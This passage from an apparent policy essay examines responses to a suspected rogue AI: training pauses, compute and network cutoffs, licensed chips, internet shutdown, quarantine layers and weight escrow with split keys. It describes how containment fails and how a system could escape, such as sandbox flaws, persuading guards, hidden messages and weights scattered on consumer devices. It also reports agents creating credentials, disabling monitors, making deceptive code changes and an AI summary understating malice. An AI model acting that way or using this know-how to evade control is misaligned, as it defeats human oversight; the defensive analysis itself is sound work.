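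The automatic pause might not have helped in September, because a reviewer acknowledged that alert. The timer should keep running until someone clears the alert, as OpenAI's separate 30-minute rule requires, not just until someone acknowledges it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they do not govern restarts of models already in use.

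### The pressure to restart

Every day of a pause costs the developer money and delays its work, while most of the harm from an early restart may fall on others. The developer in the earlier example, which bears only a tenth of the harm, would restart while suspicion was still far higher than outsiders should accept.

The direct costs of the July attack look bearable for a company of OpenAI's size. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate it probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Delay is probably the greater worry, because competitors keep working. The thezvi post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* notes that OpenAI was preparing GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after GPT-6 Astra, and that Anthropic held a clear lead with its strongest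 models.

Governments may add to the pressure to restart early. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that President Trump ruled out "putting on brakes" because he wanted to preserve the American lead over China. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to gain on it, so a joint slowdown would weaken the competitive argument for restarting early.

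OpenAI has shown it will accept some delay. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond its instructions. That decision was separate from the training pause, and OpenAI still hoped to train later models from the same base. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company's new requirements slow releases.

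Conditions for restarting are most credible when a developer sets them before it knows how burdensome they will be. Condon quotes OpenAI as saying in September that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". A company in a hurry could easily meet such a condition, and outsiders would have difficulty checking whether it had. The individual vetoes are an improvement, but everyone who holds one works for the company that the pause is delaying.

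## Cutting off compute and network access

A forced pause relies on software that stands between a model and its tools. If an agent has taken over that software, or a copy of the model is running somewhere its developer doesn't control, an order to stop may have no effect. Responders can still cut off the chips and electricity the model needs to run, and the network connection it needs to reach other machines.

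Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that a rogue AI system would need to last on a global scale: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and power. The order roughly reflects how much damage shutting each one down would do. A system can survive locally with fewer. For example, one running in a single data centre needs no robots or factories as long as people maintain the building.

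### From one account to the global internet

A wider cutoff is harder to order and leaves more innocent users without service. The times in this table are rough estimates, especially in the last three rows.

| Scale | Who can act | How fast | What else stops | How service returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One credential or account | Business using the agent, developer, cloud provider | Seconds to minutes | Programs that share the credential | Staff issue new credentials |
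| One cluster | Developer, cloud provider | Minutes to hours | Other jobs on the same machines | Staff check the machines and restart saved jobs |
| One data centre | Its operator; government by order | Minutes to hours | Every customer in the building | Staff restart power, cooling, network and services in stages |
| A cloud region | Cloud provider; government by order | Hours | Businesses and public services with no backup elsewhere | The provider restarts each site, over hours or days |
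| A national network | Network operators under government order | Hours to days | Payments, communications, remote control of equipment | Operators restore routes, then businesses clear backlogs |
| The global internet | No single authority | Days at best, and never completely | Almost everything online | Thousands of operators reconnect, with few ways to coordinate |

Products that cut off an agent's access already exist at the smallest scale. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account, and then block the credentials the agent needs, according to Axios. MuleSoft claims that the shutdown works even if the agent tries to evade it. This is plausible for credentials the business manages, but an agent may also have created its own, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

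If a suspected rogue AI is running on rented machines, the cloud provider can suspend the customer's account or withdraw access to its chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of controlling AI through hardware and classed this one as ready to use, since cloud companies already do it routinely. Suspension does not affect machines that the developer owns, and a customer can move to another provider. Providers can also see which machines are doing heavy AI work. Classifiers that use signals such as power use and network traffic have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, though researchers have not systematically tested them against disguised workloads. Distinguishing a rogue instance from another customer's ordinary chatbot would be much harder.

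Scher and Thiergart (2025) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that shutting down a whole data centre means disconnecting its backup power as well as the mains. They warn that a shutdown also stops any important non-AI computing in the building, which is a reason to keep it separate from AI computing. Where the wiring allows it, staff can unplug only the AI chips. Cutting the network first usually preserves more evidence, because a sudden loss of power erases the machines' working memory.

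A cloud region is a group of data centres that one provider runs in the same area. When a region goes offline, customers who have prepared a copy of their service in another region can switch to it, while the rest have to wait for service to return. Losing a region may not stop a model, even if its location is well known. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) notes that the models behind Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres.

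Vermeer (2025) suggests in the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* that the United States might isolate its networks from the rest of the world by making its largest network providers withdraw the routes that direct traffic to them. This would make it harder for copies of a rogue AI to cross the border, but copies already inside the country could still reach one another unless operators also divided the domestic network into separate parts.

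### Circuit breakers, escalation and the missing middle

Gruetzemacher's three severity classes differ in how much critical infrastructure a cutoff disrupts:

- Class 0 covers anything up to the disruption of one data centre. The developer can usually manage it without outside help.
- Class 1 restricts infrastructure more widely, by shutting down cloud regions, cutting or dividing networks, and disabling autonomous robots.
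- Class 2 shuts down power or production across large areas. Gruetzemacher would reserve it for an imminent threat that people will lose control of their future, with the highest level of political approval.

Each class has one version for accidents and another for adversaries. He recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents. Power grids already disconnect equipment when the current's frequency strays too far from normal, and nuclear reactors shut down when a safety reading passes its limit. An AI data centre could similarly cut its outside connections when agents start launching other agents faster than staff can follow. After separating the systems that were driving each other, staff can investigate and reconnect them.

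A quick reset would give an adversarial system another chance, so people choose each restriction deliberately and lift it only after verification. July's agents showed no sign of trying to defeat human control, but they too took advantage of a quick reset. Responders who cannot tell an accident from an adversary can combine the two approaches by letting the breaker trip automatically but requiring a person to reset it.

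Gruetzemacher also wants circuit breakers to fail safe, so that a damaged or hijacked breaker disconnects the system. This is sensible for a research cluster but would be dangerous for a power grid, where a faulty breaker could black out a country. He considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for Class 2, but he doubts that officials could reach the very high confidence that a Class 2 order requires in time to use it.

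The three classes are unevenly spaced, with an abrupt jump from Class 0 to Class 1. If shutting one data centre does not contain an incident, the incident probably involves many cooperating agents or copies in many places, so responders are unlikely to need to shut exactly two or three. They may go straight from closing one building to disrupting regions or networks, which would do far more harm to bystanders and require much more authority.

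Network logs can make the jump from closing one building to a wider shutdown less abrupt. If they show that a system copied its weights to two other sites and nowhere else, responders can close just those three buildings. Without such logs, responders have no basis for limiting the shutdown to three. Gruetzemacher describes a short "self-exfiltration window" in which a capable system has just escaped but still depends on machines that people can identify. Cutting off a single building is most useful during that window, and hesitating because of the harm it would cause could leave responders with only far more harmful options.

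### Chips that need a licence

A chip could have a built-in cutoff. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes that AI chips for data centres contain a security module that lets them run only with a valid licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically, and could stop a chip by not renewing its licence.

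The switch has to work by withholding permission to run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block any "stop" signal. A rogue system that had taken over the chip's connections could do the same.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a design that spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip. Every block performs some simple but essential part of the chip's work and goes through these steps:

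1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it to the authoriser.
3. The authoriser returns a digitally signed licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can use an old licence again.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops working.

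Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 billion transistors. To run the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

Withholding licence renewals is a slow way to stop a chip by default. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't disable innocent users' chips. A rogue system could therefore keep running for days after renewals stopped, and for longer if it slowed down. A licence that covers three days of work at full speed would last 30 days at a tenth of that speed. Responders who can reach the building could stop the chip at once by briefly cutting its power. The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip powers on, so the chip could not start work again without a new licence.

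If a network shutdown outlasted the licences, defenders would lose the use of their own AI chips along with everyone else's. As a fallback, Petrie proposes sending licences by satellite or carrying them to the site on storage devices.

A lapsed licence stops every task on the chip, harmful or not. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* mentions a softer version that would always allow a basic set of safe actions. Ansari describes a scheme, from an earlier RAND report, in which unlicensed chips would run at 1% of normal performance.

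Whoever holds the signing keys would have great power over other people's computers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents licences as a way for governments to halt AI development on hardware already in use, and names forged licences as a major risk. An attacker who stole the keys could license any chip indefinitely, and one who destroyed every copy could disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to cooperate to use the keys. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disabling political, because few states would accept another government having the ability to turn off their data centres. Researchers have proposed sharing this power among countries but have not worked out in detail how.

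Most of this research assumes that the attacker is a company or a state that physically possesses the chips. A rogue AI system without human helpers or robots couldn't cut into a circuit, so it might have to attack the software, steal the keys or persuade someone to issue a licence. Simpler licensing in firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, might therefore be more useful against a rogue AI than against a smuggler. But a system with strong hacking skills would have a good chance of finding flaws in the firmware.

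#### How far the technology and the law have come

Parts of the technology are already common. CNAS notes that iPhones use on-chip mechanisms to block unauthorised apps and that Google uses them to check the chips in its data centres for tampering. Commercial versions aren't usually built to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access, and CNAS estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to harden them.

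In April 2026, Ansari still classed hardware off-switches among ideas that lack working prototypes. If companies started serious work now, chips with these switches might be ready between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. Ansari cites a further four years for enough of them to come into use, so they might be widespread between 2032 and 2034.

U.S. law is moving towards the much smaller step of tracking chips. The Chip Security Act would require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have location tracking or inventory monitoring, so that sellers and officials can prevent them from being diverted to countries such as China. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would also require the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By November the Senate had put the act into its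 version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final bill, which Congress had not yet passed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking chips was untested and might be impossible. Nvidia has since said it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track where its processors are. Tracking could help responders find the chips a rogue system is using, at least those sold legally, but somebody would still have to switch them off.

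### Which halting mechanisms exist

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists the tools governments would need for a coordinated halt to dangerous AI work. All three authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours such a halt. The paper rates each tool's technical readiness as high, medium or low, where "low" means not even a working prototype exists. This table combines the paper's findings with Ansari's and recent events.

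| Mechanism | Status |
|---|---|
| Suspending a cloud account | In routine use |
| Cutting power to a known data centre | Possible now |
| Tracking chip shipments; inspecting data centres | High readiness, but no worldwide system |
| Gathering AI chips into a few registered data centres | Medium readiness |
| Chips that report their own location securely | Low readiness in 2025; Nvidia now offers tracking software |
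| Chips that need a licence | Proposed; no working prototype |
| Monitoring or restricting personal computers used for AI | Low readiness |
| Shutting down a system spread across personal computers | Barnett and colleagues are unsure it is feasible |

A grade of "high" means only that no technical obstacle remains. Governments already have the technical means to inspect data centres, for instance, but they would still need the legal power, trained inspectors and, for foreign sites, the other state's consent. The strongest tools in the table also work only on data centres that people already know about.

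For emergencies, Barnett and colleagues suggest denying a rogue system new resources as well as finding and switching off its hardware. Cloud providers, financial services and online job platforms could demand stronger proof that a customer is a real person, and governments could run campaigns urging people not to cooperate with the system. These steps might slow its spread while responders look for it, and most customers would notice only an extra identity check. But companies would have to build those checks before an emergency.

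### Shutting down the internet

Vermeer examined whether the United States could turn off the internet, alone and at short notice, to stop an AI whose copies had spread around the world. He found every method doubtful, even assuming an AI so dangerous that officials would accept enormous damage.

#### Withdrawing the routes

The internet is a collection of separate networks that exchange announcements of which addresses they can reach. If the largest "backbone" providers all withdrew their announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But there is no official list of these providers, many are outside the United States, and the government would need to control nearly all of them simultaneously. Monitoring systems would probably detect the disruption and automatically start to reverse it. Smaller and private networks would remain, and a capable AI might set up its own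 routes through machines it already controlled.

#### Disabling the address book

The domain name system translates memorable names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at its top. Nine of them have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer thinks the root servers may be an easier target than the backbone. However, the servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and many other machines store recent answers, so most lookups would keep working for about a day after a shutdown.

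Vermeer calls the domain name system "a solution to a human problem". A rogue AI could keep a list of numerical addresses and ignore names, so disabling the system could cut people off while the AI still communicated.

#### Disconnecting the cables

More than 1,000 internet exchange points connect networks to one another, and over 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. A small number of these exchange points and cables carry most internet traffic. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would disrupt a significant majority of that traffic. This could seriously hinder an AI system that needs to move large files, such as its own weights, between continents.

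Shutting down the internet would not cut off every copy of a rogue AI, because satellites, connections within countries and the private networks of large technology companies would still carry some traffic. A full disconnection would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and near-unanimous international agreement. Vermeer judges it infeasible without first rebuilding much of the internet.

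All three methods would at best contain the system. People would still have to find and remove it, and coordinate the search without the internet. Banks, emergency services, traffic control and much industrial equipment would also lose the network they depend on.

### The electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon detonated high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can induce damaging voltages in electronics below. At the usual benchmark strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a conductor one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts. Vermeer considers whether such a pulse could destroy the hardware a rogue AI runs on, and identifies four conditions that would all have to be met for this to work.

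Nobody can predict whether the pulse would damage the right machines. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field about tenfold, which would reduce the 500 volts in the example to 50. Large data centres may be better shielded than homes. The power grid, with its long wires, would probably sustain more damage than the chips.

The country would also need many weapons, because a single detonation reaches more than a million square kilometres but produces a field above 75% of peak strength over only about 100,000. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The detonations could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between them.

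An attack that destroyed power and communications would have to harm the AI more than it harmed the people fighting it. If the AI survived in shielded machines or backups, people would have lost both when they needed them most.

Finally, other nuclear states would have to refrain from retaliating, although the launches would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war.

Vermeer concludes that meeting all four conditions is extremely unlikely. If officials know where the hardware is, cutting the power to a group of data centres or a region would achieve the same result with far less harm. If they don't, they cannot know whether the pulse has reached it. He argues that governments should prepare coordinated local, regional and national cutoffs before a crisis. He considers using other AI systems against the rogue one more promising but still highly speculative.

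### When nobody knows where the system is

A targeted cutoff starts with a list of the machines to cut off. Barnett and colleagues warn that this list could be very difficult or effectively impossible to compile if a system has spread to personal computers or to a botnet, a network of machines that someone has secretly taken over. Internet addresses or tools that recognise AI-written text might reveal some locations, but a system that is hiding can avoid communicating.

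Large sites are easier to find than small ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests searching electricity data and the sales records of chip makers and distributors, since a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city. Neither method would reveal a few stolen machines in an ordinary office, or a rogue copy running under a customer's name in a legitimate data centre.

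Gruetzemacher describes a harder case, in which an adversarial system splits its weights into pieces and hides them on consumer devices before responders act. It leaves behind a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the model when the authorities relax their measures. He concedes that a model running this way could be extremely slow. It would also depend heavily on the network, because its pieces would have to exchange data constantly. Cutting connections should therefore disrupt it more than it would disrupt complete copies in data centres, each of which could run alone. But the dormant pieces would survive the cutoff, so responders would have to remove them before reconnecting.

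When responders can't identify the hardware, they are left with indiscriminate measures, such as cutting off every device in a region in the hope that the right ones are among them. Gruetzemacher thinks this may well be necessary in a severe incident. Not knowing which hardware is involved also makes success hard to recognise, because if the activity stops, the cutoff may have worked or the system may be waiting.

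### Permanent harm from a temporary cutoff

Cutting off compute or network access is technically reversible, because engineers can restart a data centre and reconnect a network, but the effects on people may not be. If responders shut down a cloud region for six hours and a city's ambulance service depends on it, the service can resume afterwards, but a patient may have died because an ambulance came too late.

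Harm like this grows over time, often in jumps as reserves run out. A hospital's generator might last two days and a pharmacy's stock a week. Gruetzemacher expects that losing digital infrastructure for days could severely disrupt supply chains, since the businesses that move food and medicine now depend on it. He considers power the most dangerous thing to cut, and notes that countries with cold winters could be especially vulnerable to a loss of natural gas. Class 2 measures would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people.

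He proposes that responders use a class of measures once the damage from the incident is of roughly the same order as the damage those measures would cause. That threshold is probably too low when the evidence is uncertain. Under the loss rule set out earlier, deaths from an outage belong in C, the loss that occurs whether or not the system is rogue. Leaving aside any extra loss if it is innocent, a cutoff is better than doing nothing only if

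P × (1 − r) × H > C

If responders are 50% sure and the cutoff would prevent half of the harm, H has to be more than four times C. Only harm that the cutoff can still prevent belongs in H. This excludes damage that the system has already done, though that damage may be evidence of what the system will do next.

Preparation can reduce C. Hospitals and emergency services can keep backup systems in another region and practise switching to them. Operators can house essential computing away from AI chips, so that unplugging the chips does not stop it. Governments can stock food and medicine and make power supplies less dependent on any one source. Gruetzemacher argues that officials who know people can survive a shutdown are more likely to order one when it is necessary. They may also be more willing to order one on weak evidence, so a country that makes cutoffs safer would need to be just as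 careful about who can order them and what those officials must prove first.

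## Quarantine and weight escrow

Once responders control every copy of a suspected system that they can find, they no longer need to cut off a region to stop it, but they still have to decide whether to study the model in quarantine or hold its weights in escrow. A model running in quarantine can look for a way out, which it can't do while its weights are encrypted in escrow. Responders without an isolated environment they trust should therefore start with escrow, as OpenAI in effect did with its research model in July 2026, and consider quarantine later.

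### The layers of isolation

A quarantine needs several layers, because any one of them may have a flaw that nobody has found.

| Layer | What it prevents | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Software sandbox | Use of files, programs and tools outside an approved list | A flaw in the software that enforces the list |
| Virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) | Direct control of the hardware | A flaw in the simulation; weak separation around AI chips |
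| Separate machines | Contact with other projects through shared hardware | Changes to the machines' built-in software that survive a restart |
| No network connection | Contact with the internet and the rest of the company | A cable that someone connects for convenience; radio signals from the hardware |
| Controlled staff access | Theft, and persuasion of untrained people | A trained employee who is deceived, bribed or acting on conviction |

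In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) propose nesting containment layers so that a system must break an inner one before it can attack the next. They would put alarms in the outer layers, where the system has trouble finding them, so that staff can shut it down after the first breach. The paper is about how to test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, when nobody knows its aims.

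Disconnecting the network is the best-known layer of quarantine, but Babcock and colleagues warn that it doesn't stop a system from falsifying its logs, spoiling a test or tampering with the hardware. Isolating a large model on separate machines is also complicated, because it runs on many computers at once, and these must stay connected to one another but to nothing else.

The software layers have a poor record. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) reports that every major sandbox and virtual machine checked against a public database of security flaws had had a critical flaw in the previous two years. In 2026, models escaped from internal tests at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

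The 2016 paper also explains why a system without hostile aims might break out. In its example, an AI whose only goal is a high score learns to play Super Mario Brothers. It finds that exploiting bugs in the game raises its score, then that exploiting bugs in the software running the game raises it further, and it ends up controlling the server. OpenAI's agents in July were also focused on a score.

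Babcock and colleagues list six requirements for a container. It should:

- block unintended ways in and out, including radio interference and files left over from earlier tests;
- keep logs out of the system's control;
- shut the system down automatically when it crosses a limit, using "tripwires" that it can neither remove nor study;
- let staff repeat a test on the same inputs and get the same result;
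- return the hardware to a clean state afterwards;
- prevent separate tests from communicating.

No software available in 2016 met all six. The sixth would have made a large difference at OpenAI, where agents working on separate tasks coordinated through a shared service.

Stronger isolation slows research. Babcock and colleagues call a measure "light" if it is about as much trouble as a new software library, "medium" if it noticeably slows the work, and "heavy" if it severely limits what anyone can do with the system. They expected competing developers to refuse heavy containment because they would fall behind their rivals. This objection is weaker for a suspected rogue system, since it is already out of service and only the investigators have to work under the restrictions.

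### Learning from a system that can influence the investigators

Investigators can learn about a quarantined system only through channels that may also let it influence them. Its answers to their questions may sway them. If they ask it for a program, someone may run the program outside the quarantine. Even an image it produces can contain a hidden message or exploit a flaw in the software that displays it.

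Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012) examines the simplest version of this problem, an "Oracle AI" that acts on the world only by answering questions. It analyses various methods of controlling such a system and finds that control is difficult even with this narrow design.

In informal experiments, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, played a confined AI in conversations with volunteers who played its guards. He persuaded some of them to let him out even though they stood to lose money, and other people later repeated the result. The experiments show that a guard with good reason to refuse may still give in, but they were games between people with nobody in danger, so they can't establish how often a real AI system would succeed.

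One defence is to limit how much the system can say to investigators. Babcock and colleagues mention allowing only a few yes-or-no questions. Twenty such answers can form only about a million different messages, far too few for a tailored argument. But the system can still lie, and investigators can't ask it to explain itself. They could instead allow longer answers and alter them at random to disrupt hidden messages, though this would do little against open persuasion.

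Letting another AI read the answers first creates a different problem, because that AI may understate bad behaviour. Comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quote a footnote from the July investigation about an AI reader that summarised one agent's deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious. When the investigators had a second AI review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. The investigators found no sign that either AI had deliberately played the behaviour down, but anyone who read only the summaries would have been misled.

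Staff are easier to protect than the public, because few people need to deal with the system and their employer can screen and train them. But Babcock and colleagues point out that these people could face extremely clever trickery. The action that frees a system may also look harmless, such as plugging in a device. A sensible precaution is to divide the work so that no one who talks to the system can change its isolation. A second team can review the conversations, and staff can wipe the system's memory between sessions so that it doesn't gradually learn about the people questioning it.

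Babcock and colleagues also recommend hiding information that would help a system escape, such as manuals for its hardware and books on psychology. They argue that this is practical because researchers control everything a contained system learns from. Most of that advice comes too late for a language model already under suspicion. Developers train these models on huge amounts of public text, which probably included material on psychology, computer security and containment. Investigators can still conceal the details of their own quarantine.

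### What logs alone do not show

A log shows what a system did once, in one situation. Investigators can run the model again to find out how often it would do the same thing and what would make it stop.

Suppose a log shows that an agent disabled a monitor after one of its tools failed. Investigators can't tell from the log whether the failure was an important trigger, so they put the model back in the same position 200 times, and it disables the monitor in 60 of them. They then repair the tool and repeat the test. If the number falls to 2, the broken tool was an important trigger, and better tools would remove much of the danger. If it stays near 60, the tendency probably doesn't depend on the tool, and repairing it would achieve little.

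Investigators can run earlier checkpoints through the same test to see when in training the behaviour appeared. Knowing this would help them decide which versions to lock away. They can also study the model's internal calculations as it runs. This gives them evidence that doesn't depend on the model's account of its motives, although researchers can still interpret only part of what they find. The investigators of the July attack could do none of this with the research model, because OpenAI had locked it away.

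Good behaviour in quarantine is weaker evidence than bad behaviour. Babcock and colleagues expect a system that knows about a test to try to pass it, even if it lacks the quality the test measures. Suppose a rogue model would behave well in 80% of quarantine tests and an innocent one in 99%. A clean result lowers the odds that the model is rogue by only about a fifth, whereas misbehaviour makes those odds 20 times higher.

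This is a reason to involve outside experts, who may think of tests that the developer's staff did not. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, tested an Anthropic model. The non-profit OpenMined placed the model and the institute's biology questions in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that hides its contents even from the parties using it. This kept the weights hidden from the institute and the questions hidden from Anthropic. After setup, the test took less than two hours.

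A developer could use the same arrangement to let outsiders examine a suspected system without giving them a copy that they could lose. However, the trial used an ordinary model and a fixed set of questions, while an investigation would need long, open-ended sessions. An enclave also doesn't protect an investigator from what the model writes.

### How weight escrow works

Nobody has an established procedure for putting a suspected AI system into escrow, but a sound one would probably have these steps:

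1. **List every copy.** Staff search for the weights, backups, checkpoints and compressed versions, including any held by cloud providers and partners. They also look for derivatives, such as models that someone made by training the suspected one further. They compare the list with storage and network records, because people forget copies.
2. **Encrypt one reference copy.** They record its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file that changes if any part of the file changes. They store the software and settings needed to run the model, then check that they can decrypt everything.
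3. **Remove the rest.** Staff delete the other copies. If a backup was already encrypted, destroying its key makes it unreadable, even if the tape is hard to reach.
4. **Split the key.** Several holders each receive a share, so that no one person can decrypt the weights.
5. **Set the conditions.** A written agreement states who may study the model, what evidence would justify releasing or deleting it, and when the holders must next decide. It also states what happens if they can't agree.
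6. **Audit.** Outsiders check that the reference copy is intact, that the holders still have their shares, and that no other copies have turned up.

Mistakes are most likely in the first step. OpenAI missed a checkpoint in July, and none of the later steps will cover a copy that is missing from the list. Step 3 is the only one that responders cannot undo, so they should not start it until they have tested the reference copy. They may also want to keep some checkpoints in escrow, because investigators could later use them to trace the fault.

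Part of the audit needs no access to the weights. *Proof of retention*, which covers stored models in general, proposes that a developer regularly publish a short mathematical proof that it still holds a file matching a registered fingerprint. Anyone could check the proof, and it would reveal nothing about the file. An auditor would first have to confirm that the fingerprint belonged to the real model, because a developer could otherwise register and keep a file of zeros instead.

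The proposal presents proving that a copy of the weights exists as safer than escrow because it creates no new copies. But the method was designed to prevent secret deletion, while responders to a rogue system worry more about secret copies, and a proof that one copy exists does not show how many others there are.

Special chips could make the search for copies much easier. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes "model locking", in which chips encrypt a model's weights during training and an outside body, such as a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators, controls the decryption keys. The paper treats model locking as a way to delay or control deployment, not as a complete safeguard against loss of control. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that weights could leave a chip only in encrypted form, perhaps readable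 only by certain other chips. If those chips were all in a quarantine laboratory, a forgotten backup elsewhere would be useless to a thief. Developers would have to adopt the chips before training the model.

### Splitting the key

Threshold secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir devised in 1979, divides a key into n shares so that any k of them recover it, while k − 1 reveal nothing about it. This is better than cutting the key into five pieces and giving one to each holder, because each piece would reveal part of the key and losing any piece would make the weights unreadable.

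The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and three points determine a parabola. To require three shares, a computer hides the key in the formula of a parabola and gives each holder one point on it.

Say the key is 42. The computer picks two random numbers, here 17 and 8, and forms

f(x) = 42 + 17x + 8x²

It keeps only the remainder after dividing each result by 101, a prime number larger than the key. The five shares are then f(1) = 67, f(2) = 7, f(3) = 64, f(4) = 36 and f(5) = 24, and the key is f(0). The first three holders can recover it with the formula

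f(0) = 3·f(1) − 3·f(2) + f(3) = 201 − 21 + 64 = 244

which leaves a remainder of 42. Other groups of three use the same method with different multipliers.

If only the first two holders cooperate, they can work out that the key is 180 + f(3). But f(3) could be any number from 0 to 100, and each value would give a different key. All 101 keys remain equally likely, so the two holders have learned nothing about which is correct. Real keys are far larger, but the reasoning is the same. This protection doesn't depend on the limits of today's computers, so a more capable AI could not recover the key by calculating faster.

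The choice of k balances two dangers. Suppose each of five holders has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, for example by theft or bribery. With a threshold of three, the chance that at least three are compromised is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

The key may also become unrecoverable if too many holders lose their shares. The table assumes an independent 5% chance of that as well.

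| Shares needed, out of 5 | Chance that the key is exposed | Chance that the key is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

Requiring three of five key shares to decrypt the weights is a good compromise if exposing the key and losing it are equally bad. For a very dangerous model, responders might prefer to require four, because losing the key would amount to deleting the model, while exposing it could free the system.

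#### Why five colleagues are not five holders

The 0.12% figure assumes that the holders fail independently. Five employees of one company don't meet that condition. They probably log in through the same system, rely on the same administrators and answer to the same chief executive. An intruder, a court order or an instruction from management could affect all of them.

Even a small shared risk can greatly reduce the benefit of splitting the key. Suppose each holder still has a 5% chance of being compromised, and 2 percentage points of that come from a single event that would compromise all five. The chance of exposure rises from 0.12% to about 2%, which is about 17 times as high. If the whole 5% came from shared events, five holders would be no safer than one.

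The risk of exposure also grows over time. If each holder's 5% risk of compromise recurs every year and nobody replaces the shares, each holder has about a 79% chance of being compromised at some point in 30 years, and the key has about a 93% chance of being exposed. In any long-term escrow, holders should therefore exchange their shares every year for new ones that don't work with the old. Three holders would then have to be compromised in the same year to expose the key, which lowers the 30-year risk to about 3.4%.

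Splitting the key does not protect it while it is in use. Whenever three holders combine their shares for a study, the whole key exists on some computer, and anyone who controls that computer could copy it. The holders should combine shares only on an isolated machine, then encrypt the weights under a new key when the study ends.

### Who should hold the weights

The choice of custodian matters as much as the encryption, because a legitimate decision to release the weights bypasses every lock.

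| Custodian | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Already has the weights and knows how to run them | Profits from an early release; one management controls every holder |
| A government | Has secure sites and can resist a company's lawyers | May want the model's abilities for itself; policy can change after an election |
| An outside institution | Has no product to sell | May lack money and strong security; becomes an attractive target |
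| Several rivals jointly | Each has a reason to stop the others from using the model | May block the return of an innocent model; could learn trade secrets |

Secret sharing lets several institutions divide custody of a suspected rogue model's weights, since none of them is trustworthy enough to hold the weights alone. The developer could keep the encrypted file, so it would never have to be moved, while five bodies held shares of the key: the developer, a national security agency, a foreign AI safety institute, a rival company and a university. Any three shares would decrypt the file, so a thief would need the file and three shares, and two holders could not release the model by themselves. No company or government should control three shares, directly or by giving orders to other holders.

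If three of the five holders destroy their shares of the key, the other two can't recover it, and the encrypted copy becomes unreadable. But a holder could secretly keep a share after claiming to have destroyed it, so auditors should also watch staff delete the encrypted file. The arrangement also lets three holders destroy the model without anyone else's consent, which could conflict with a legal duty to preserve evidence, such as the one in the proposed *AI Kill Switch Act*.

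There seems to be no detailed public proposal for third-party escrow of dangerous AI systems that specifies the custodian, the split keys and the conditions for release. The closest idea in AI governance research concerns training. Ansari reviews proposals in which a large training run could start only after several parties had all approved it cryptographically, so any one of them could block it. Requiring every party's approval is reasonable for starting something dangerous, but it is risky for storage because losing a single key share would destroy the model.

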